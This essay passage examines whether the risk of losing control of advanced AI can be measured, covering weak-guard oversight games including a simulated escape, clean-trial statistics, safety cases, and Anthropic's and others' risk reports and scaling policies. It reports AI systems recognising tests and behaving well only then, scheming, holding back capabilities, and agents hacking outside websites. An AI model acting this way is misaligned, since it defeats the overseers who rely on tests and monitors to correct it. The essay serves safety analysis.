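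Engels and colleagues tried to show what such a calculation could look like. They had AI models play games in which a weaker model, the guard, oversees a stronger one. In one game, the stronger model hides a flaw in a computer program and the guard looks for it. In another, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the guard picks the answer it thinks is correct. The researchers measured how the results changed with the models' general ability. They then calculated how well a chain of guards would work if each model that passed became the guard for a slightly stronger one.

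They rated ability on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. When the final model was rated 400 points above the first guard, the chain succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in the debates, 13.5 percent in the hidden-identity game Mafia, 10.0 percent in the search for hidden code and 9.4 percent in a simulated escape. A guard that guessed would be right half the time in the debates, so that result is less encouraging than it looks.

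These figures show how someone could turn a vague worry into a measurement. They don't estimate the danger from any real system, because the researchers had instructed the models to play the parts, but the method would become more informative as the games became more realistic.

Engels and colleagues also calculate a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. If developers build one new system a year and each has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, the half-life is under seven years, while at a 0.25 percent chance it is about 277 years.

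### Did anyone calculate the odds of burning the atmosphere?

Engels and colleagues call the probability of losing control the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the Manhattan Project. In the popular story, he allowed the first nuclear test only after learning that the chance of destroying the world was below about three in a million.

Physics Today reports that at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing heat that made more nuclei fuse until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, said he never believed it and soon found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

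A written calculation also survives, which Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin completed in 1946, a year after the test, though physicists had settled the matter among themselves earlier. It compares how fast fusion would add energy to the hot air with how fast the air would lose energy as radiation. Where the three were unsure, they chose the most dangerous assumption, for example that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided. The losses were still greater than the gains at every temperature. The smallest ratio of losses to gains was about 1.6, at a temperature far beyond what the bombs of the day could produce. The three still recommended further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

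The three-in-a-million figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had talked to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage, which says that Compton would have abandoned the project if the chance had been higher than that, but that the calculated figure was "slightly less". Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. After a radiation physicist repeated the number in print in 1975, Bethe rejected it, writing that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He had been slightly more cautious after the war, when Time quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

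The number also varies between retellings. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and the newspaper report *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* both give one in three million. Engels and colleagues, who call the story apocryphal, give three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high.

The 1946 report contains no probability of catastrophe, so it is a better precedent for a safety argument based on worst-case assumptions than for calculating a risk. The physicists could make such an argument because they knew which reactions to consider and how hot air loses energy. They could also check their reasoning against nature. In an essay that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* republished in 2020, Bethe compares the air around a bomb with the inside of stars, where similar reactions take millions of years. AI researchers have no comparable equations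 for what a superintelligence would try to do, and no natural examples to study.

Even a calculation based on good physics can understate the risk, because it may contain a mistake. Suppose there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation contained a serious mistake, and a 1 in 10 chance of ignition if it did. The total risk would then be at least 1 in 10,000, over 30 times the supposed limit of three in a million, however reassuring the calculation was. Such mistakes do happen, and the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb made one.

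### How many clean trials would be enough?

Where theory can't supply a probability, developers can try to measure one. Suppose they test a system *n* times, each test is independent of the others and resembles real use, and the system never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a perfect record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

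A system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such test series, so the developers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is lower.

| Limit to be shown | Testing needed without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 0.25 percent | 1,200 trials |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 trials |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |
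| 1 in 100 million per year | 300 million years |

To show a failure rate below 0.25 percent, developers would need about 1,200 trials with no failures, or about 1,900 with one failure.

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years to accumulate 340,000 years of flight, so airlines do not test each new model that long before selling tickets. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and multiply the rates of independent ones. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

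Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, explained in 1993 why this does not work for software. Copies of a program share its mistakes, and separate teams writing programs for the same job may make similar mistakes. Showing that the programs fail independently enough to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure would itself require an impossible amount of testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year. They asked what a clean record reveals about the future if engineers begin with no particular idea of the failure rate. After *T* hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

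*T*/(*T* + *t*)

So a program that has run perfectly for 1,000 hours has only an even chance of running perfectly for the next 1,000. Its chance of lasting another million hours is about one in a thousand. Engineers can justify more confidence with other good evidence, such as a very simple design, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence rather than the testing.

### Why AI breaks the formula

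Running enough trials is easier for AI than for aircraft, since developers can copy a model and run 30,000 trials in parallel. Anthropic's agents took more than a billion actions in August. At that rate, three billion actions would take about three months, and if none of them caused a catastrophe, the formula would put the risk below one in a billion per action.

However, the formula does not apply here because these actions were not realistic trials of the danger. Nearly all of them gave the agent no chance to take control of anything. Similarly, 30,000 trips along the ground would not show that an aircraft is safe to fly. A representative trial would need a system able to take control, in conditions where it could succeed, and running that trial would be the first critical try.

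Developers can instead stage an opportunity for dangerous behaviour, for example by letting a model find what looks like a way to copy itself out of the company. This test is useful if the model doesn't recognise it as a test. But suppose a dangerous model recognises 99 percent of the tests and behaves well in all of those. Only 300 of 30,000 trials would then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and the developers wouldn't know which 300. If the model behaved well in every trial, the results would support a risk limit of only 1 percent, not the one in 10,000 the developers thought they had shown.

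The trials may also be much less independent than they look. If testers write 3,000 versions of each of ten scenarios, a model that behaves well in one version of a scenario will probably behave well in most of the others. In the worst case, the 30,000 tests amount to only ten independent trials, and ten clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 26 percent. The earlier results also become less informative when the company trains a new model or gives the old one more freedom to act.

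A few tests that can distinguish safe models from dangerous ones may therefore be more useful than a million ordinary ones. Suppose experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is secretly dangerous. If a dangerous model would pass a test every time, the estimate stays at 20 percent however often the model passes. If the test catches half of all dangerous models and never rejects a safe one, a pass lowers the estimate to about 11 percent. After the model passes seven such tests, the estimate would be below 0.25 percent, provided that each test catches half of the dangerous models that passed the others. It is difficult to find seven tests that are different enough, and to know how many dangerous models each would catch when nobody has a collection of them to try it on.

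### What is a rough estimate good for?

Companies already accept some risk whenever they release a model, usually without saying how much. Koessler and colleagues think this is a good reason to use even rough numbers. A company that sets a limit in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Measuring every danger in the same units also helps it notice if it is spending heavily on a small risk and neglecting a larger one. And when critics can see the estimate, they can challenge a particular assumption, which is hard to do with a general assurance that the company takes safety seriously.

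But a limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different people to assess each one. For a biological attack, the steps might be coming up with a workable plan, then acquiring the pathogen, growing it, preparing it and releasing it. If the assessors give each of these five steps a 30 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded, the estimated chance of the whole attack is 0.24 percent, just under a limit of 0.25 percent. If the true figure for each step is 60 percent, the chance of an attack is 7.8 percent, which is 32 times the estimate even though each assessor was wrong only by a factor of two.

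Estimates for AI catastrophe differ by far more than that. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considers the probability of losing control negligibly small, while Dario Amodei put it at 10 to 20 percent in 2023. Tegmark's estimate is 90 percent, and Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom above 99 percent. Some of these estimates are for extinction and others for loss of control, and only some assume that superintelligence will be built.

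Even one person's view can be hard to determine. Engels and colleagues list Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped create modern AI, among those who think loss of control is the default outcome. But Fortune reported that Hinton told an interviewer the chance of AI taking over was "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess". He was more confident that the chance was between 1 and 99 percent, and thought nearly all experts could agree on that.

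A regulator would therefore have to decide whose estimate to use. Using the lowest, LeCun's, might let everyone proceed, while using the highest, Yampolskiy's, would stop everyone. The middle estimate from a panel would be less extreme, but it would depend heavily on who chose the panel.

A strict limit makes some of this disagreement irrelevant. If the limit is 0.25 percent, risks of 10 percent and 90 percent are both far too high. Even Hinton's lower bound of 1 percent is four times the limit, so a regulator who accepted that bound could refuse permission without a better estimate. To grant permission, the regulator would need evidence precise enough to distinguish 0.2 percent from 2 percent, which neither testing nor expert opinion can yet provide for a system able to take control.

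## Could a reasoned safety case replace the guarantee?

Many regulators use a risk figure but also ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. If such an argument could justify running a powerful AI system, developers might be able to meet the required standard in time even though a proof is decades away.

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor (Habli, Hawkins et al., *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). Before that, regulators mostly checked whether operators followed detailed rules. With a safety case, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to show how its design meets it, which suits technology that changes faster than regulators can update rules. The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing did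 so after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017.

Nobody has strong evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible. They also mention a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case but was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that writing the safety case had become a paperwork exercise, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

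### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope states which system the case covers, who may use it and how long the case remains valid. The objectives state what counts as safe enough. The evidence includes test results, forecasts and expert opinions, and the arguments explain why the evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. Reviewers should assume that the system is unsafe until the arguments convince them otherwise.

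Their example is a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The table fills in their sketch for one danger, a biological attack.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
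| **Top claim:** the model meets the objective | The three claims below | None of them yields a figure as precise as 1 in 10 million |
| Experts know which abilities would make a model dangerous | Interviews with named experts, and a list of risks that outsiders have checked | An attacker might find a route the experts missed |
| The model lacks those abilities | Capability tests, and attempts by outside specialists to get dangerous help | The testers may have used poor prompts, or the model may have held back |
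| It will still lack them after a year of better prompting and add-on software | A forecast based on past improvements | A new technique might add more than the forecast allows |

If a reviewer is 90 percent sure of each of the three supporting claims, and her doubts about them are unrelated, she can be only about 73 percent sure that all three are true. To be 99 percent sure of all three, she would need to be about 99.7 percent sure of each. If one claim is false, the model might still be harmless, but the developer has not shown that it is.

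Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be good enough, even for near-future models. They expect early cases to use looser objectives, such as staying below certain capability thresholds.

### Why the easiest argument expires

The example uses an inability argument, which is the easiest kind to support because developers can test what a model can do. Buhl and colleagues list three other kinds. In a control argument, the developer shows that safeguards would stop the model from causing harm even if it tried. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer shows that the model reliably doesn't cause harm, even though it could. In a deference argument, the developer relies on other AI systems that have verified that the model will not cause harm.

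An inability argument works only until a model acquires the ability. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect developers to need the other three kinds of argument, which don't yet have well-established methods. The stakes will also be higher by then. Because a capable model might behave well just to pass its tests, developers may have to show how it works internally, which they can't yet do.

A control argument can work for a while, but it relies on an inability claim, that the model cannot get past the safeguards, which also stops holding if the model becomes capable enough. A deference argument leaves a similar problem, because the developer then has to show that the AI systems doing the checking are trustworthy. For a system strong enough to escape correction, most of the case would therefore depend on evidence that the system is aligned, and the lack of that evidence started the debate about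 guarantees.

One advantage of a safety case over a proof is that developers can combine several incomplete kinds of evidence. If a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and its safeguards would stop nine out of ten attempts to cause a catastrophe, the remaining risk is about 1 percent. That is far from a guarantee, but some people would accept it.

### What safety engineers object to

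In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, three researchers at the University of York argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases start only once a model is finished, and justify its release on the grounds that testers found nothing seriously wrong. But an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during tests. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep updating it until they retire the system.

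They also find mistakes in the arguments themselves. One published template goes straight from test results to the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no explanation of why those results are enough. Another proposal would turn successful arguments into fixed standards, although industries adopted safety cases partly to get away from fixed rules.

The complaint about timing is a little harsh on Buhl and colleagues, who recommend starting a safety case while planning a training run and updating it after release. The York researchers acknowledge this but think Buhl and colleagues discuss it too briefly.

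Their own case study covers models that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears aligned while pursuing other aims. For each danger, the developer has to describe the controls it used during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the model learns dangerous facts from its training data, and there is too much data to remove them all, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Since users can sometimes get around the refusals, the developer also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

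The York researchers also want companies to keep a log of known hazards and agree on industry standards, as carmakers do. They would want managers to consider some dangers before training begins, such as the risks of a design whose reasoning people cannot read. This would be a clear improvement for anyone worried about loss of control, because a safety case finished just before release would come too late if a model could escape during training or internal use.

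They are less convincing on deceptive alignment. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training a model to reason about safety rules cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and suggest that a developer might accept the scheming that remains. But these rates were measured in tests, and a dangerous model might recognise a test and behave well during it.

They would also apply the British rule that lets operators stop reducing a risk once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Without an upper limit on risk like the one nuclear regulators set, a developer that had done everything practicable could go ahead with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

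The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of 2025 also comes from York and shares an author, Ibrahim Habli, with the critique. Habli and colleagues want a safety case to weigh safety openly against other values such as fairness, connect the technical claims with the social ones, and build on established safety practice. Their case combines four arguments, covering ethics, the wider system around the AI, any single-purpose models, and any general-purpose model. For example, an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis should not suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose blood pressure is already high. To show that it won't, the developer needs both doctors' knowledge of the danger and evidence that training penalised the mistake.

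A hospital would learn much more from such a case than from tests of the model alone. Habli and colleagues also point out that a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon cannot cause the harm by itself, because somebody has to want the weapon and obtain the materials. That is a good point about misuse, but with loss of control, the model itself may have the harmful aim and look for the means to achieve it, so the developer can rely less on the model's surroundings to prevent harm. For general-purpose models, the BIG argument also draws mainly on evaluations, audits and attempts to break the safeguards, and it has no new source of evidence about alignment.

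### Will companies produce strong cases in time?

Ryan Greenblatt, who suggested limiting the existential risk from one company to 0.25 percent over its lifetime, argued in 2025 that companies would probably be unable to show they met such a limit. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, he puts their chance of making a strong enough safety case below 20 percent.

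One obstacle is that someone could steal the model and run it without the company's safeguards. The safety case would therefore have to show that the company could withstand top-priority hacking operations by the most capable states. Greenblatt doubts that any company can manage this within four years.

The other obstacle is scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 15 percent chance that the evidence will look good enough for him to lower his estimate of scheming to around 3 percent. Even then, the company would need further evidence strong enough to cut the risk about 13-fold, to 0.23 percent. Safeguards might help, but he sees about a 40 percent chance that the company couldn't achieve even a tenfold reduction and stay competitive. That reduction would leave the risk at 0.3 percent, still slightly over the limit.

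On optimistic assumptions, he expects AI to add the equivalent of about six years of safety research. Five of those years would come from AI that makes research ten times faster, and the company would need a safety case for that AI too, because it might sabotage the work.

Greenblatt doesn't expect companies to stop if they fail to make a safety case. A pause long enough to make one could last many years and destroy a company's position at the frontier. He thinks a company that is notably more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't pause alone, because it could use its AI to reduce the danger from the others. He expects companies to continue even if they believe they impose a 5 percent existential risk each year, though some might stop if they thought the risk was above 50 percent. He would therefore like researchers to look for clear evidence of danger, which might persuade other people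 to act, and to spend less time on tests that would matter only if the results were reassuring.

The York researchers see Greenblatt's criticism of safety cases as similar to their own, since he too wants developers to focus on collecting evidence. But his forecast also depends on how companies behave under competition, so better engineering practice would only partly address it.

### What Anthropic has published since

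Anthropic has come closest to publishing safety cases of this kind. It began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). It then published the first regular edition of its *Risk Report* in February 2026, an update for its Mythos Preview model in April, and a 186-page edition in August. Anthropic's rating of the risk from misaligned models has worsened.

| Date | Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment |
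|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) links the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August argument has eight main claims. Anthropic considers known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in some. For each, it asks how likely the problem is, how much harm it could do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would miss. It concludes, for example, that severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".

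This looks like a trustworthiness argument backed by a control argument, but Anthropic's evidence of alignment also depends heavily on an inability argument. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning about a plan without leaving traces that people could read. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The inability argument might no longer hold for a more capable model.

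Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, adds that the evidence for this first claim comes from tests, in which a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them. He also doubts that Anthropic would notice a problem quickly. Its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents, but the company only found out when events at OpenAI prompted a review. He still thinks "low" is a reasonable rating for now.

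The February edition contained a factual error that nobody at Anthropic knew about. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company later discovered the gap and corrected the document. Its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the chats they checked, but the company now thinks it more likely that other such gaps exist.

The assessments of automated research show how quickly an inability argument can weaken. In February, Anthropic wrote that its best model was far from able to fully automate research in key fields, and rated the danger very low. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. By August, Anthropic was watching for AI progress to reach twice its pace from before AI began to help. It said this had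 not happened, but with less confidence than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

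METR (2026) had also agreed in March that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, although it considered several supporting claims weak. Its confidence was partly based on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody could safely collect the same evidence about a system able to take control.

These publications do not yet test Greenblatt's forecast, because the models fall short of the AI he has in mind. No one can tell either whether a "low" risk is above or below his 0.25 percent limit. Anthropic's overall conclusion also differs from that of a safety case, which has to show that the system is safe enough, however useful the company is. In February, Anthropic judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because staying at the frontier allowed it to do other beneficial things.

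### Who judges the case, and what if it fails?

Buhl and colleagues want different people to write and review a case, ideally with an independent third party among the reviewers. A regulator could also commission a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. The York researchers object that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. Still, a reviewer asked to find a fatal flaw seems more likely to find one than a reviewer asked to confirm the developer's reasoning. Regulators would also need staff who understand frontier AI, and might have to offer unusually high salaries to attract them.

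For now, Anthropic has considerable power over its reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR also saw extensive private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. He adds that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a firm.

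Even a fully independent reviewer can do little if a failed case has no consequences. After the February edition, Anthropic built more capable models despite METR's finding that part of the argument was inadequate. In August it decided not to release its strongest model, Model 2, but Axios reported that it was not slowing development broadly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a critic's complaint that the company has dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot provide enough assurance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

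If a company has no duty to stop development when its safety case is inadequate, the safety case serves only as documentation. It is still useful, since outsiders can find mistakes in it and the company may fix them. But the company can also continue development even after a damning review.

British law has required safety cases from offshore oil operators since 1992. An operator whose case fails can usually repair the platform and try again, because engineers know how to make platforms safe enough. If nobody knows how to do the same for an AI system that could escape human correction, a similar law would stop every company from running one. Buhl and colleagues accept much of this, writing that developers should not deploy sufficiently advanced systems until they can make an adequate case. If governments worldwide applied that rule to training as well as deployment, it would amount to a halt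 on such systems, though work on weaker ones could continue.

Such a halt could be much shorter than one that lasted until somebody found a proof. In the earlier example, it would last six years instead of 16 if the reviewer accepted convincing test results. But she would also have to be able to reject a weak case after five years, when the waiting companies badly wanted her to approve it.

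## What do AI companies and governments require today before going further?

Before an AI company trains or releases a more capable model, it has to follow its own rules and any laws that apply to it. None of these rules or laws requires a guarantee of alignment. The table lists what the company must show, who judges it, and what happens if the company falls short.

| Rules | What the developer must show | Who judges | If it falls short |
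|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Why the benefits of its models justify the risks | Anthropic, with some outside review | It may still go ahead |
| OpenAI's framework | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce severe risks | OpenAI | It holds back the release and, at the highest level, stops development |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Safeguards that suit the capabilities reached | Google DeepMind | It may hold back release or development |
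| White House accord | Controls and audits, in general terms | The companies, their boards and outside evaluators | No legal penalty |
| California law | That it follows its own published framework | The state attorney general and the courts | A fine |
| New York law, from 2027 | Much the same | A state office and the attorney general | A fine |
| European Union law | That it has assessed and reduced the largest risks | The European Commission | A fine, or an order to withdraw the model from sale |

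No government in the table has clear power to stop a company from training a model. Some companies' own frameworks include promises to stop development, but the companies can change those promises.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policy listed the safeguards Anthropic had to have ready before its models reached each level of dangerous capability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called this "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment is premise 1 of the argument for a halt, with "acceptable" risk as the standard and Anthropic deciding whether it has been met.

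The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund show growing over time in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor heading recklessly towards a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be unconditional. Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest rewrite, concedes in *responsible scaling policy v3* that people could easily get that impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

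Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise altogether. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is that if one company paused to make its models safer while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

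The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger, because declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any frontier developer that relies heavily on an AI system capable of sabotaging its work make "a strong argument" that the system will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to describe such a system's abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk in its regular risk reports. It expects to meet the recommendation too, but does not promise to. Its promise to follow the more demanding recommendations, such as security against the most capable state hackers, applies only if it is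 confident that the other relevant developers are following them too.

Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether to go further. If it justifies going ahead partly by citing the risk that rivals create anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must approve the report. Since April, Anthropic has also let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

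Williams and Freund, who study AI policy at the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. But they also recognise that the old promise could have led a leading company to stop work, and that this sacrifice would have made its warning of danger credible. A report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but defends going ahead will not cause the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without publishing as much in return.

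### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

One threshold in Anthropic's new policy concerns AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a large part of the cause, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years of ordinary progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power would normally multiply the effective size of training runs by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

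Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based the decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR had already calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had reached 1.97 times the earlier rate by mid-July.

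Anthropic recommends that a developer at this threshold make strong arguments for three claims. The first is that attackers backed by the most capable states cannot use or steal the models to cause a catastrophe. The second is that the company's own staff, including the chief executive, cannot do so either. The third is that the models did not acquire dangerous goals in training, or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves for some other reason. This third claim is very close to what people who want a guarantee are asking for, but they want something nearer to proof than the argument Anthropic would accept.

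Anthropic's own duties are lighter. It must keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, run ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically, try hard to break its own safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. If it did all of this, it could continue even if it failed to make any of the three arguments. Its old policy would have required it to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels, even at a lower threshold for automated research.

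The change may have made Anthropic more candid. Admitting that a model has reached a threshold now has much milder consequences for the company, so it has less reason to ignore evidence that one has. But for people outside the company, thresholds were valuable mainly because Anthropic had to act when a model crossed one.

### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. Nine contained conditions for holding back a release, and eight contained conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy was one of the eight, but Anthropic has since removed its promise to pause.

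Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Safeguards during development matter for loss of control because a system able to escape could do so before any decision to release it.

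Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. The company groups them into misuse, AI research and misalignment. Its framework deals with misalignment more directly than OpenAI's, whose tracked categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Meta's wording is the bluntest of the group, stating that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk.

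Each of the three companies chooses its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it says so publicly and judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google likewise notes that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones.

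### Can every developer point to the others?

These exceptions rest on marginal risk, meaning the risk a developer adds beyond what other developers would create anyway. Suppose one company has released a model that will help anybody make a pathogen. If a second company releases a similar model, its marginal risk is close to zero because terrorists could already use the first, so refusing to release the second would protect almost nobody.

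But the first company could have reasoned the same way if it expected the second to release its model regardless. Each would then judge its own added risk to be negligible, both would go ahead, and the public would face the full risk. A rule that lets any developer proceed when its marginal risk is small can therefore let every developer proceed, however large the total risk is.

The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because a second misaligned system adds another chance of something going wrong, whatever the first one does. If five companies each run a system with an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.6 percent. Each company adds about 1.8 percentage points to the risk from the other four, nearly the full 2 percent. So a company can't excuse a system that might escape by saying that its rivals' systems might escape too. It would have to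 argue that its presence makes the others safer, for example through its research, which is much harder to check.

Marginal-risk reasoning can still correctly describe one company's options. If Anthropic alone stopped frontier development, the world might be no safer, but that doesn't make it acceptable for every company to continue.

One way for AI developers to stop without falling behind is for every developer to promise to stop when the others do, provided each can check on the rest. At present, each can wait for another to go first. Anthropic acknowledges that voluntary promises have limits, writing that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reply that a company that believes this should push harder for regulation.

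### From pausing to pacing

In 2026, people at the AI companies began pushing for ways to slow AI development. The July statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support tools for doing this, now has 1,386 signatories from frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote in a comment on the statement that the effort can work only if it is international and that a bad effort could make things worse.

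In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

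He proposed three steps. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance. He stressed that pacing does not mean halting model training.

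Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he writes, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and used it to advance alignment. The public would also have more time to decide how it wants the technology used.

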